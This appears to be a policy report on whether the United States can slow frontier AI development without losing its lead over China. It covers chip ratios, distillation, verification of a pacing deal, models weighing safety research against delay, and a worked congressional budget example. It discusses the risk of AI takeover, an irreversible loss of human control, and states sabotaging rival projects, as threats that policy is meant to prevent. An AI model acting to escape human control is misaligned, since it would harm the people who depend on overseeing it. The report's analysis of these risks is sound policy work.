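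A development pause would stop the companies that hold the lead. Its effect depends on how big the lead is, where it comes from, and what China would do in the meantime.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at CFR, said in July that China was staying six to eight months behind. In October, Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the China analyst Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months.

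Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores supports a similar answer. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the index. The first American model to beat that score came out on 23 April, six months earlier.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for models that anyone can download. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%. A 3% gap and a six-month gap can both be right, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

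These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can use. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it hasn't released (*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*). American companies hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

A six-month lead also matters more when AI is improving faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be less than twice as long.

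How much the lead matters depends on what AI is used for. The Cipher Brief considers it almost meaningless for the military, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a government could field some new capabilities within weeks. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for hacking, which needs only software, than for weapons, which take time to build and learn to use.

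### Where the lead comes from

Most of the American lead comes from chips. In May 2025, the United States had 77% of computing capacity and China had 12%, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives 75% and 15% for clusters of AI chips in the same month. These figures imply an American advantage of between 5 to 1 and 6.5 to 1. More recent estimates are higher, at 7 to 1 from Freedom Frequency and 9 to 1 from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

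China makes few of the chips it uses. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad. The White House says that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

Sullivan thinks smuggling and remote access raise China's effective share from about 4% to nearly 40%. If he means that China can use 40% as much computing as the United States, the American advantage is only two and a half to one. Nobody outside the two governments can be very confident which ratio is closest to the truth.

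China has advantages in talent and energy. Segal notes that it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, although the United States attracts the best ones. Wang thinks they come for higher pay and better access to computing. China's electricity is cheap and plentiful. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that data centres used 184–231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and 140 in China. This gap is much narrower than the gap in AI computing, partly because American companies have better chips and partly because data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI. This suggests that a shortage of chips holds China back more than a shortage of power.

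Federal research money helps train talent, but it protects the American lead much more slowly than export policy does. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites IFP's projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips, the United States would add only about twice as much.

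The office that polices chip smuggling had about $50 million a year for that work, according to the essay, or a little over 1% of what agencies had for AI research. For a member of Congress who cares mainly about staying ahead of China, increasing that budget is a better first step than increasing research grants.

### What China spends and what it wants

China publishes no equivalent of the American tables on AI research spending. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that Chinese public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018. They were more confident that it was not tens of billions. The total may have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic writes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but that figure covers several years and includes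 chip factories.

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company was selling AI to the Pentagon at the time. The two governments' AI research budgets may be similar in size, and either could be larger.

Company spending is easier to compare. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

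China's published plans barely mention AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention it at all. The initiative is meant to get AI into factories, services and other industries, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would probably require.

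American companies have overstated the threat before. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch.

All this is good evidence that the Chinese state is not now running a crash programme to build AGI, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States stopped. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A company that copies frontier models six months late will reach AGI six months late, whatever the government plans. And a government that sees AI mainly as a way to improve factories could change its mind after seeing what AGI did for a rival.

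### If American companies slowed down

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI. It said AI could let an authoritarian government watch and repress its people without needing loyal officials, and could also shift the military balance. If the two countries were level in AI, companies on both sides would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks would also put Washington in a better position to negotiate with Beijing about safety.

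To achieve this, it proposes tightening export controls, punishing distillation attacks, and promoting American AI abroad. In a distillation attack, a company sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic would gain commercially from the last two measures, and none of the three is a research programme.

The paper doesn't rule out slowing down. If a large lead makes careful testing possible, some of that lead has to be available for testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which published the paper, called for a slowdown four months later.

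tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how big the gap would be if American companies slowed. Some Chinese progress is home-grown. The rest depends on the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the American frontier stopped moving, the second kind of progress would eventually dry up.

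The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if frontier AI development stopped. If China is six months behind now, it would advance at about half its present speed. The table estimates how long a six-month lead would last at that slower speed and under the simpler assumption that China would not slow down.

| American companies' speed | Time until the lead is gone if China keeps its present speed | Time until the lead is gone if half of China's progress depends on America's |
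|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 1 year |
| Half of today's | 1 year | 2 years |
| Three quarters of today's | 2 years | 4 years |

On either assumption, a delay of a few weeks would reduce the US lead only slightly, while a halt of a year or more would probably eliminate it. Anthropic's proposals to stop smuggling and distillation would make the right-hand column more realistic, and so would also make a slowdown safer.

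Parrack is more optimistic and argues that an advantage in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in models. A leading American company has about three and a half times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could therefore give up some of its lead to improve its safety and security, and still match China's research using a fraction of its chips. Moving as fast as possible may not even save time, since OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

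One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing when the United States couldn't. If the United States had nine times China's computing and four companies shared it equally, each would have more than twice as much as China. If it had only two and a half times as much, each company would have about 60% of China's total, and a pooled Chinese project could pull ahead. The argument that America can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on how accurately we can estimate China's access to chips.

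Whether or not the United States slows down, China could steal the files that make up a leading American model, which would immediately erase most of the US lead. Parrack would use a slower pace to improve security, and public research money could help with that.

### How a surge could start the race it is meant to win

A security dilemma arises when one country's attempt to protect itself makes another feel threatened. The second country responds, and both end up less safe. If the United States announced a $100 billion project to build AGI, with a computing cluster on a military base and a general in charge, Chinese leaders would have good reason to start one of their own. A larger budget for university computing would alarm them much less.

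Language can have this effect even without spending. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said it had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled the danger mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level.

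Suppose one team's capability is 0.8 and the other's is 0.5, both know this, and each would find a rival's victory as bad as disaster. The weaker team drops all precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then limit its safety level to about 0.3, the size of its lead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 90%. If the teams minded losing less, both could be more careful.

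In the model, a bigger lead leaves more room for safety, which is consistent with Anthropic's view. The danger rises with more teams and greater hostility between them. A Manhattan-style project might merge American teams, but it would probably increase hostility with China. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The model assumes that only the first system matters and that safety always slows a team down, though OpenAI's lost months give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

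In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an AGI Manhattan Project. They argued that China would be more likely to sabotage such a project than to accept being left permanently behind. China would start with cyberattacks and might eventually strike data centres, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". They recommended instead deterring any bid for superintelligence, keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and building more chips at home.

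Schmidt and Wang were unlikely critics of such a project. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission that proposed the $32 billion target. Only weeks before criticizing the idea, Wang had told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War".

Their standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's progress and knew who had attacked it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt both conditions. In that collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack because it wrongly believed a rival was close to a breakthrough, and that victims may struggle to trace covert sabotage. Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead, while Miles Brundage thinks speed itself leads people to cut corners.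 James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. If he is right, coming second would harm the United States but would not leave it defenceless.

RAND has tested how American officials might react to a Chinese AGI programme. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised the president during an invented crisis. In the scenario, intelligence agencies first reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

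Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Their advice depended heavily on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those most worried about China wanted to speed up American AI or hold Chinese AI back, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. All had to judge technical claims from China and from a company seeking government help, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

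The exercise assumes a Chinese moonshot, so it can't show how likely one is. The assumed spending of $200 billion in one year is nearly four times what Alibaba plans to invest over three years. But the exercise illustrates the security dilemma, since participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. It is also a good reason to fund independent testing before a crisis.

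### Talks and verification

The United States and China planned an AI dialogue for September 2026. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use it to define urgent safety concerns and share research. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from AEI, a more conservative think tank, argued that any American slowdown would need matching Chinese restraint. In early October, Sullivan said China was not ready for an agreement on pacing, though he expected some diplomacy eventually. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance.

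Verifying a deal to slow down would be hard but perhaps not impossible. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the case that such a deal could be verified. About 99% of the relevant computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. *AI 2040* still gives this kind of deal only a 5–20% chance.

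One estimate puts the chance that a secret project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win below 10%. A reader objected that China might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret project failed. The objection is fair, but cheating would risk exposure, after which the United States could speed up again with far more chips.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about arms control for AI. Military and civilian systems often look identical, so inspectors would need access to each country's military and economic secrets. A limit on total computing avoids part of this problem, because counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. Federal research on verification could help with the rest.

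### Evidence that would settle more of the argument

The clearest sign that China was racing would be a government order pooling computing from several companies for one project. Other signs would be a large new budget explicitly for AGI, or power supplies and buildings far beyond what companies needed to serve customers. A single impressive model would be much weaker evidence, because distillation and rented American chips might explain it. Anthropic says Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private, but they could be doing that to make money.

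To show that it would match a slowdown, China would have to give something up. Beijing could declare its large data centres, let outsiders test a monitoring device in one of them, or delay a training run after an American company delayed one. More safety testing would be a smaller but useful sign. As of 2025, only three of China's 13 leading AI developers had published any safety evaluation results.

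Washington could also learn from a limited slowdown. If the leading American companies agreed to one lasting three months, the testing centre could measure the gap before and after. If the gap narrowed by the full three months, that would suggest China can advance at its present speed without new American models to copy. If it barely narrowed, a longer slowdown would look much less risky.

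## Whether delay would make advanced AI safer

A slowdown that uses up part of America's lead over China is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer, which depends on how companies use the extra time. A year spent learning to control stronger models may remove a lot of danger, while a year spent running a model they can't fully control adds a year of danger.

How much risk a delay would remove depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out how productive the research would have to be before a government could promise both safety and speed.

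### How time turns into safety

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%, while total compute doubles every six months. The modeled period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

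The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It can come from running a model or from advancing to a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The risk from running a model lasts as long as the model is in use. The risk from advancing depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Both risks grow as AI gets stronger, so about three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months.

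Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both dangers by the same percentage and keeps protecting people from later, stronger models. A month of safety research using 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger.

If safety research achieves nothing, delay increases the risk, because a slower company takes the same steps in capability but spends more months running dangerous models. Gan calculates that restricting capability research enough to add a year would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers work with older AI models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

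The one exception is a year's pause at the start, which would lower the risk by almost five points even if nobody learned anything, because compute would keep growing and the company would later pass through the dangerous stages faster. But this result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, and many people who worry about AI would reject that assumption.

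### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan imagines a government that promises never to let danger exceed a set limit. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might need about a year to catch up.

The ceiling is a rate of 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in any month. With no safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a rate of 2.82 a month, at which catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The arithmetic goes as follows:

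1. Dividing 2.82 by 0.0492 gives about 57, so safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous.
2. Halving the danger about 5.8 times achieves that (2^5.84 ≈ 57).
3. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months.
4. The company has 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30).

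If it were half as productive as assumed, the reduction would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. A government could still hold to the ceiling by slowing development whenever danger reached it, but this would require about 25 months of delay, or 52 months at a quarter of the assumed productivity. Either delay is much longer than most estimates of the American lead.

Productivity must be at least 0.57, but that would be enough only if every chip did safety research for all 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model. The 0.57 figure also excludes the danger from advancing.

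Gan found a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety research. Compute quadruples in that year, so the company can then repeat its original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

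| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Value customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| Guaranteed policy | 0.69 of that | 8% | 13% |
| Guaranteed policy | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy if productivity is known to be as assumed | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% loss looks modest because AI services are worth much more after development has finished. Over the first two years, customers lose all of the services' value under the guaranteed policy and about half under the cheapest one.

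It's hard to imagine a real company following the guaranteed policy. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the rules are, but companies buy chips with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers. A company with no sales for two and a half years would probably stop buying chips. The policy is much less useful as a plan than as proof that a government could keep both promises in principle.

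A monthly ceiling also protects people less than it seems to. If danger stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The guaranteed policy does better because danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A law that capped the total risk would address the problem more directly.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan acknowledges that these figures are judgments. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The paper also includes a further guess that strict safety rules, enforced by outside assessors, would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%.

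The assumed productivity comes from that last guess. Gan treated the strict rules as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk to 40%. The model can't be used as evidence that delay works, because it assumes that delay works. It is better for checking what else someone must accept if they believe it does.

Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites a group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger, the required productivity stays at 0.57, but if the ceiling stays the same, the promises become much easier to keep. With a full-speed risk of 10%, for example, the danger would be about 13 times lower throughout. Safety research would then have to cut it only about fourfold, which would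 take around six months and require productivity of about 0.2.

### Pausing early or late

The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with capability researchers' compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Later pauses help less, and those that start after about month 16 increase the risk, because the company already has a very dangerous model running while it waits.

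Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 is that researchers learn more from stronger models. Gan tested a version of this. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best pause would start in month nine. It would cut the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. In that case, a government that isn't sure how close the dangerous stage is would lose little by pausing too early.

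### The price of waiting

Delay would also postpone the benefits that advanced AI could bring. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster, with society learning about the danger only gradually. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, because more would be at stake before anyone understood the danger. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear some of the harm.

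Their argument is about using a technology, so it doesn't necessarily support slowing research. A government could follow it by delaying the use of AI in power grids longer than in customer service.

Charles Jones weighed growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Society can choose when to stop using AI. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, society should continue for 40 years. Survivors would be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If extra income matters less than that to people who are already rich, society should stop after four or five years, with an extinction risk of about 4%.

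*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a government acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop advanced AI if some risk remained. That refusal can reverse only if life keeps getting better without limit as people get richer, and even then the government would spend heavily on safety.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

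By comparison, 1% of GDP would be about $300 billion a year, roughly 70 times what federal agencies had for all AI research in 2025. But these figures measure what safety would be worth. A budget also depends on how much the spending would reduce the danger, since money that left the danger unchanged would be wasted however large the danger was.

The strongest argument against waiting comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom considers only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, many people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived far longer.

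Bostrom's calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. If people now have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their expected lifespan even with a 97% chance that it kills everyone. Deciding when to build it requires a different comparison. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so even if superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The pauses in Gan's main scenario easily meet this threshold, but a pause in which nobody learns much could fall short.

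This is why Bostrom can accept enormous risks and still often favour a short pause, taken after developers have built a very capable system but before they fully deploy it. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Someone who counts future generations would usually wait much longer, because extinction would take far more lives than the delay could.

### What is known about the productivity of safety research

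The most encouraging evidence comes from AI that does safety research. In the safety project that IFP described, Anthropic's models achieved about four times as much as the human researchers. If AI could speed up all safety research that much, the 0.57 threshold would be easy to meet. Gan's main scenario may be too pessimistic here, because in it better AI makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research no faster.

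But that project gave the models a result they could measure and improve. AI seems to be very good at safety research of this kind, but poor at deciding what to measure. Models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which is closer to original safety work.

Safety research is also hard to judge, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes a method prevents the way doctors can count the patients a drug saves. Growiec and Prettner argue that alignment has to work the first time a system is powerful enough to take control, because people may get no second chance. Success on today's models is only indirect evidence that it will work then. They also say experts agree that the standard method of training chatbots with human ratings won't be enough for AI that can do every job.

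Safety research can be hard to distinguish from capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could call the same project either one.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a year or two of safety research would achieve, and the evidence can't settle it. Researchers do find and fix real faults in models, so safety research achieves something, but the evidence is far too weak to rule out that its productivity is below 57% of what Gan assumed.

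### Why a six-week delay gained two or three days

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a small test of what slowing down means in practice. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

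Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue during the delay. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a better training method in December. A model started in November might have missed it, but a model started in January can use it from the beginning, which makes up for part of the lost time.

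The company can also keep improving its existing models through later stages of training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine an OpenAI idea for limiting how good pretrained models may become. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher from. They still favour the limit, but warn that companies would store up unused discoveries and could catch up quickly once the limit ended. A rival could also steal those discoveries.

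Measures that affect daily research do more:

| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
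| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | Very rapid, AI-driven progress | About a year |

The first five estimates are from Lifland, and those for the waits assume that companies apply the wait to every improved model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Since both sets of estimates rely on one group's model, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

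The compute limit comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It has a larger effect because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capability research. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting that to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress at first ((15/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52). Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up longer-lasting rules.

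Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be more valuable than the small delay itself. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to work that includes alignment. If they stayed for only six weeks, they would still contribute about 12 person-years of work.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the independent evaluators inside the company could report what those employees worked on and whether the next model was safer as a result.

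### What public money could do, with or without a pause

Safety research can also be increased without a pause. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models companies moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing capability research. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. With the same limit on what customers lose, the best rule that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by at most one percentage point more. These results support beginning safety work now, but a 51% risk would still be appalling, so they are a poor reason to dismiss a longer slowdown.

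The government itself can't afford to buy much compute for safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $154 billion a year at their latest quarterly rate. If 5% of that went to safety research, as in Gan's scenario, doubling that amount would cost about $7.7 billion, nearly twice the federal AI research budget. By Gan's formula, safety knowledge would then grow only about 21% faster, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

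Public money would achieve more if it helped everyone find out which safety methods work. For example, the testing centre could pay one team to hide flaws in AI models and other teams to find them without knowing what to look for. Repeating the exercise on stronger models would show how much of what the teams learned still applies. These tests would provide better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than a guess, though they wouldn't measure it directly. They could also reduce the cost to customers of keeping both promises, which would fall from 13% to about 4% if officials could be confident that productivity was as high as Gan assumed, and not merely above 0.69.

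Safety research would be useful even without a pause because companies could adopt the best methods while they kept building AI systems. Publishing the results would also help developers that can't afford large safety teams, though some findings about how to defeat safeguards would have to stay secret.

Government spending on safety research would be worth more during a pause. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast when companies move their capability compute to safety research as when they use all their compute to serve customers. Companies would have the chips and many of the researchers. The government could provide independent evaluators, secure places to work with dangerous models, and a list of problems worth solving, but it would need to pay for these before the pause. Research money can take a year and a half to reach its recipients, so a programme Congress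 created on the first day of a 12-month pause might not start until the pause was over.

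## How the best budget changes with timeline beliefs: a worked example

Congress has to set a research budget before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. A small table of payoffs can show how the best choice changes with beliefs about timelines. The payoffs are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose there are three possibilities. AGI could arrive before 2030, AI could improve gradually and AGI could take longer, or progress could stall. Congress can choose a spending surge, a pause, or staged funding, which releases money in steps as evidence comes in.

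| | Near AGI | Gradual progress | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 100 | 20 | −40 |
| Staged funding | 65 | 40 | −10 |
| Spending pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each score is the benefit to the country minus the cost, compared with a spending pause in the same world. A pause therefore scores 0 in every world, whether AGI turns out well or badly.

The scores depend on a few assumptions. If AGI is near, a surge does best because it pays for testing, security and other work that helps within a year or two, while staged funding starts smaller and can't pay for all of it in time. If progress is gradual, a surge loses much of its value to rushed hiring and higher pay. If progress stalls, a surge has paid for a lot of work that nobody needs, while staged funding stops after the first step.

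### How likely near AGI has to be

The expected value of a policy is its average payoff, with each world weighted by its probability. Suppose near AGI and gradual progress each have a 40% chance and a stall has 20%:

- Surge: (0.4 × 100) + (0.4 × 20) − (0.2 × 40) = 40
- Staged funding: (0.4 × 65) + (0.4 × 40) − (0.2 × 10) = 40

The surge and staged funding tie, and a pause is worth far less, at 0. If the chance of a stall stays at 20% and the chance of near AGI is *p*, the surge is worth 80*p* + 8 and staged funding is worth 25*p* + 30. The surge is therefore better only if near AGI is more than 40% likely.

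Beliefs about a stall matter much less to the choice between a surge and staged funding. If a stall were impossible, near AGI would need at least a 36% chance for the surge to be the better choice. If a stall had a 50% chance, near AGI would need at least a 45% chance. People making this choice should therefore mainly debate how likely near AGI is.

The weighted forecasts described earlier give about a 40% chance of AGI before 2030, which is right at the tie. This match is a coincidence because the payoffs are made up, but it shows how a small disagreement about timelines could change the best budget.

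A pause is the best choice only under much more extreme beliefs. If near AGI is ruled out, staged funding is worth 40 − 50*s*, where *s* is the chance of a stall, so a pause beats it only when a stall is more than 80% likely. If near AGI has a 10% chance, a stall must be more than 85% likely. Once near AGI has more than about a 13% chance, no belief about the other two worlds makes a pause the best choice. A pause beats a surge more easily. If near AGI is ruled out, it does so whenever a stall is more than one-third likely.

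### Avoiding the worst mistake

Someone who doesn't trust any of these probabilities can compare regrets instead. In the near-AGI world, for example, the best policy, a surge, scores 100 and staged funding scores 65, so staged funding has a regret of 35.

| | Near AGI | Gradual progress | Stalled progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Staged funding | 35 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
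| Spending pause | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Staged funding has the smallest worst-case regret, but only by five points, and a slightly different guess about the payoffs would reverse the order. The pause is clearly the worst option because it does badly if AGI is near.

### What a better forecast is worth

If Congress knew how AI would progress, it would choose a surge if AGI were near, staged funding if progress were gradual, and a pause if progress stalled. With probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, those choices would be worth 56 on average (0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 0). The best choice without that knowledge is worth 40, so a perfect forecast would add 16, the most any forecast could add.

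Suppose Congress had a more realistic forecast, from a testing centre that could correctly tell whether AGI was near 80% of the time in each world. Congress would choose a surge if the centre said yes and staged funding if it said no. The average payoff would be 93 in the near-AGI world, 36 with gradual progress and −16 in a stall, or 48.4 overall. The forecast would raise the overall payoff by 8.4, about half the value of perfect foresight.

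Information has value only if it might change a decision. If near AGI already had an 80% chance and the other two worlds 10% each, a surge would still be the better choice even after the centre forecast that AGI was not near, so the forecast would add nothing. Better measurement is most useful to a government that is undecided.

### Adding danger

So far, the example has assumed no catastrophes in the near-AGI world. Suppose a catastrophe would subtract 10,000 points, a hundred times the surge's best score, and that a surge makes one slightly more likely than staged funding does, perhaps by helping companies build AGI before they can control it.

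Each extra 0.1 percentage points of risk lowers the surge's score in the near-AGI world by 10 points (0.001 × 10,000), and its lead over staged funding there is only 35 points. If the surge adds more than 0.35 percentage points of risk, staged funding does better in that world as well as in the other two, so the surge is not the best choice under any belief about timelines.

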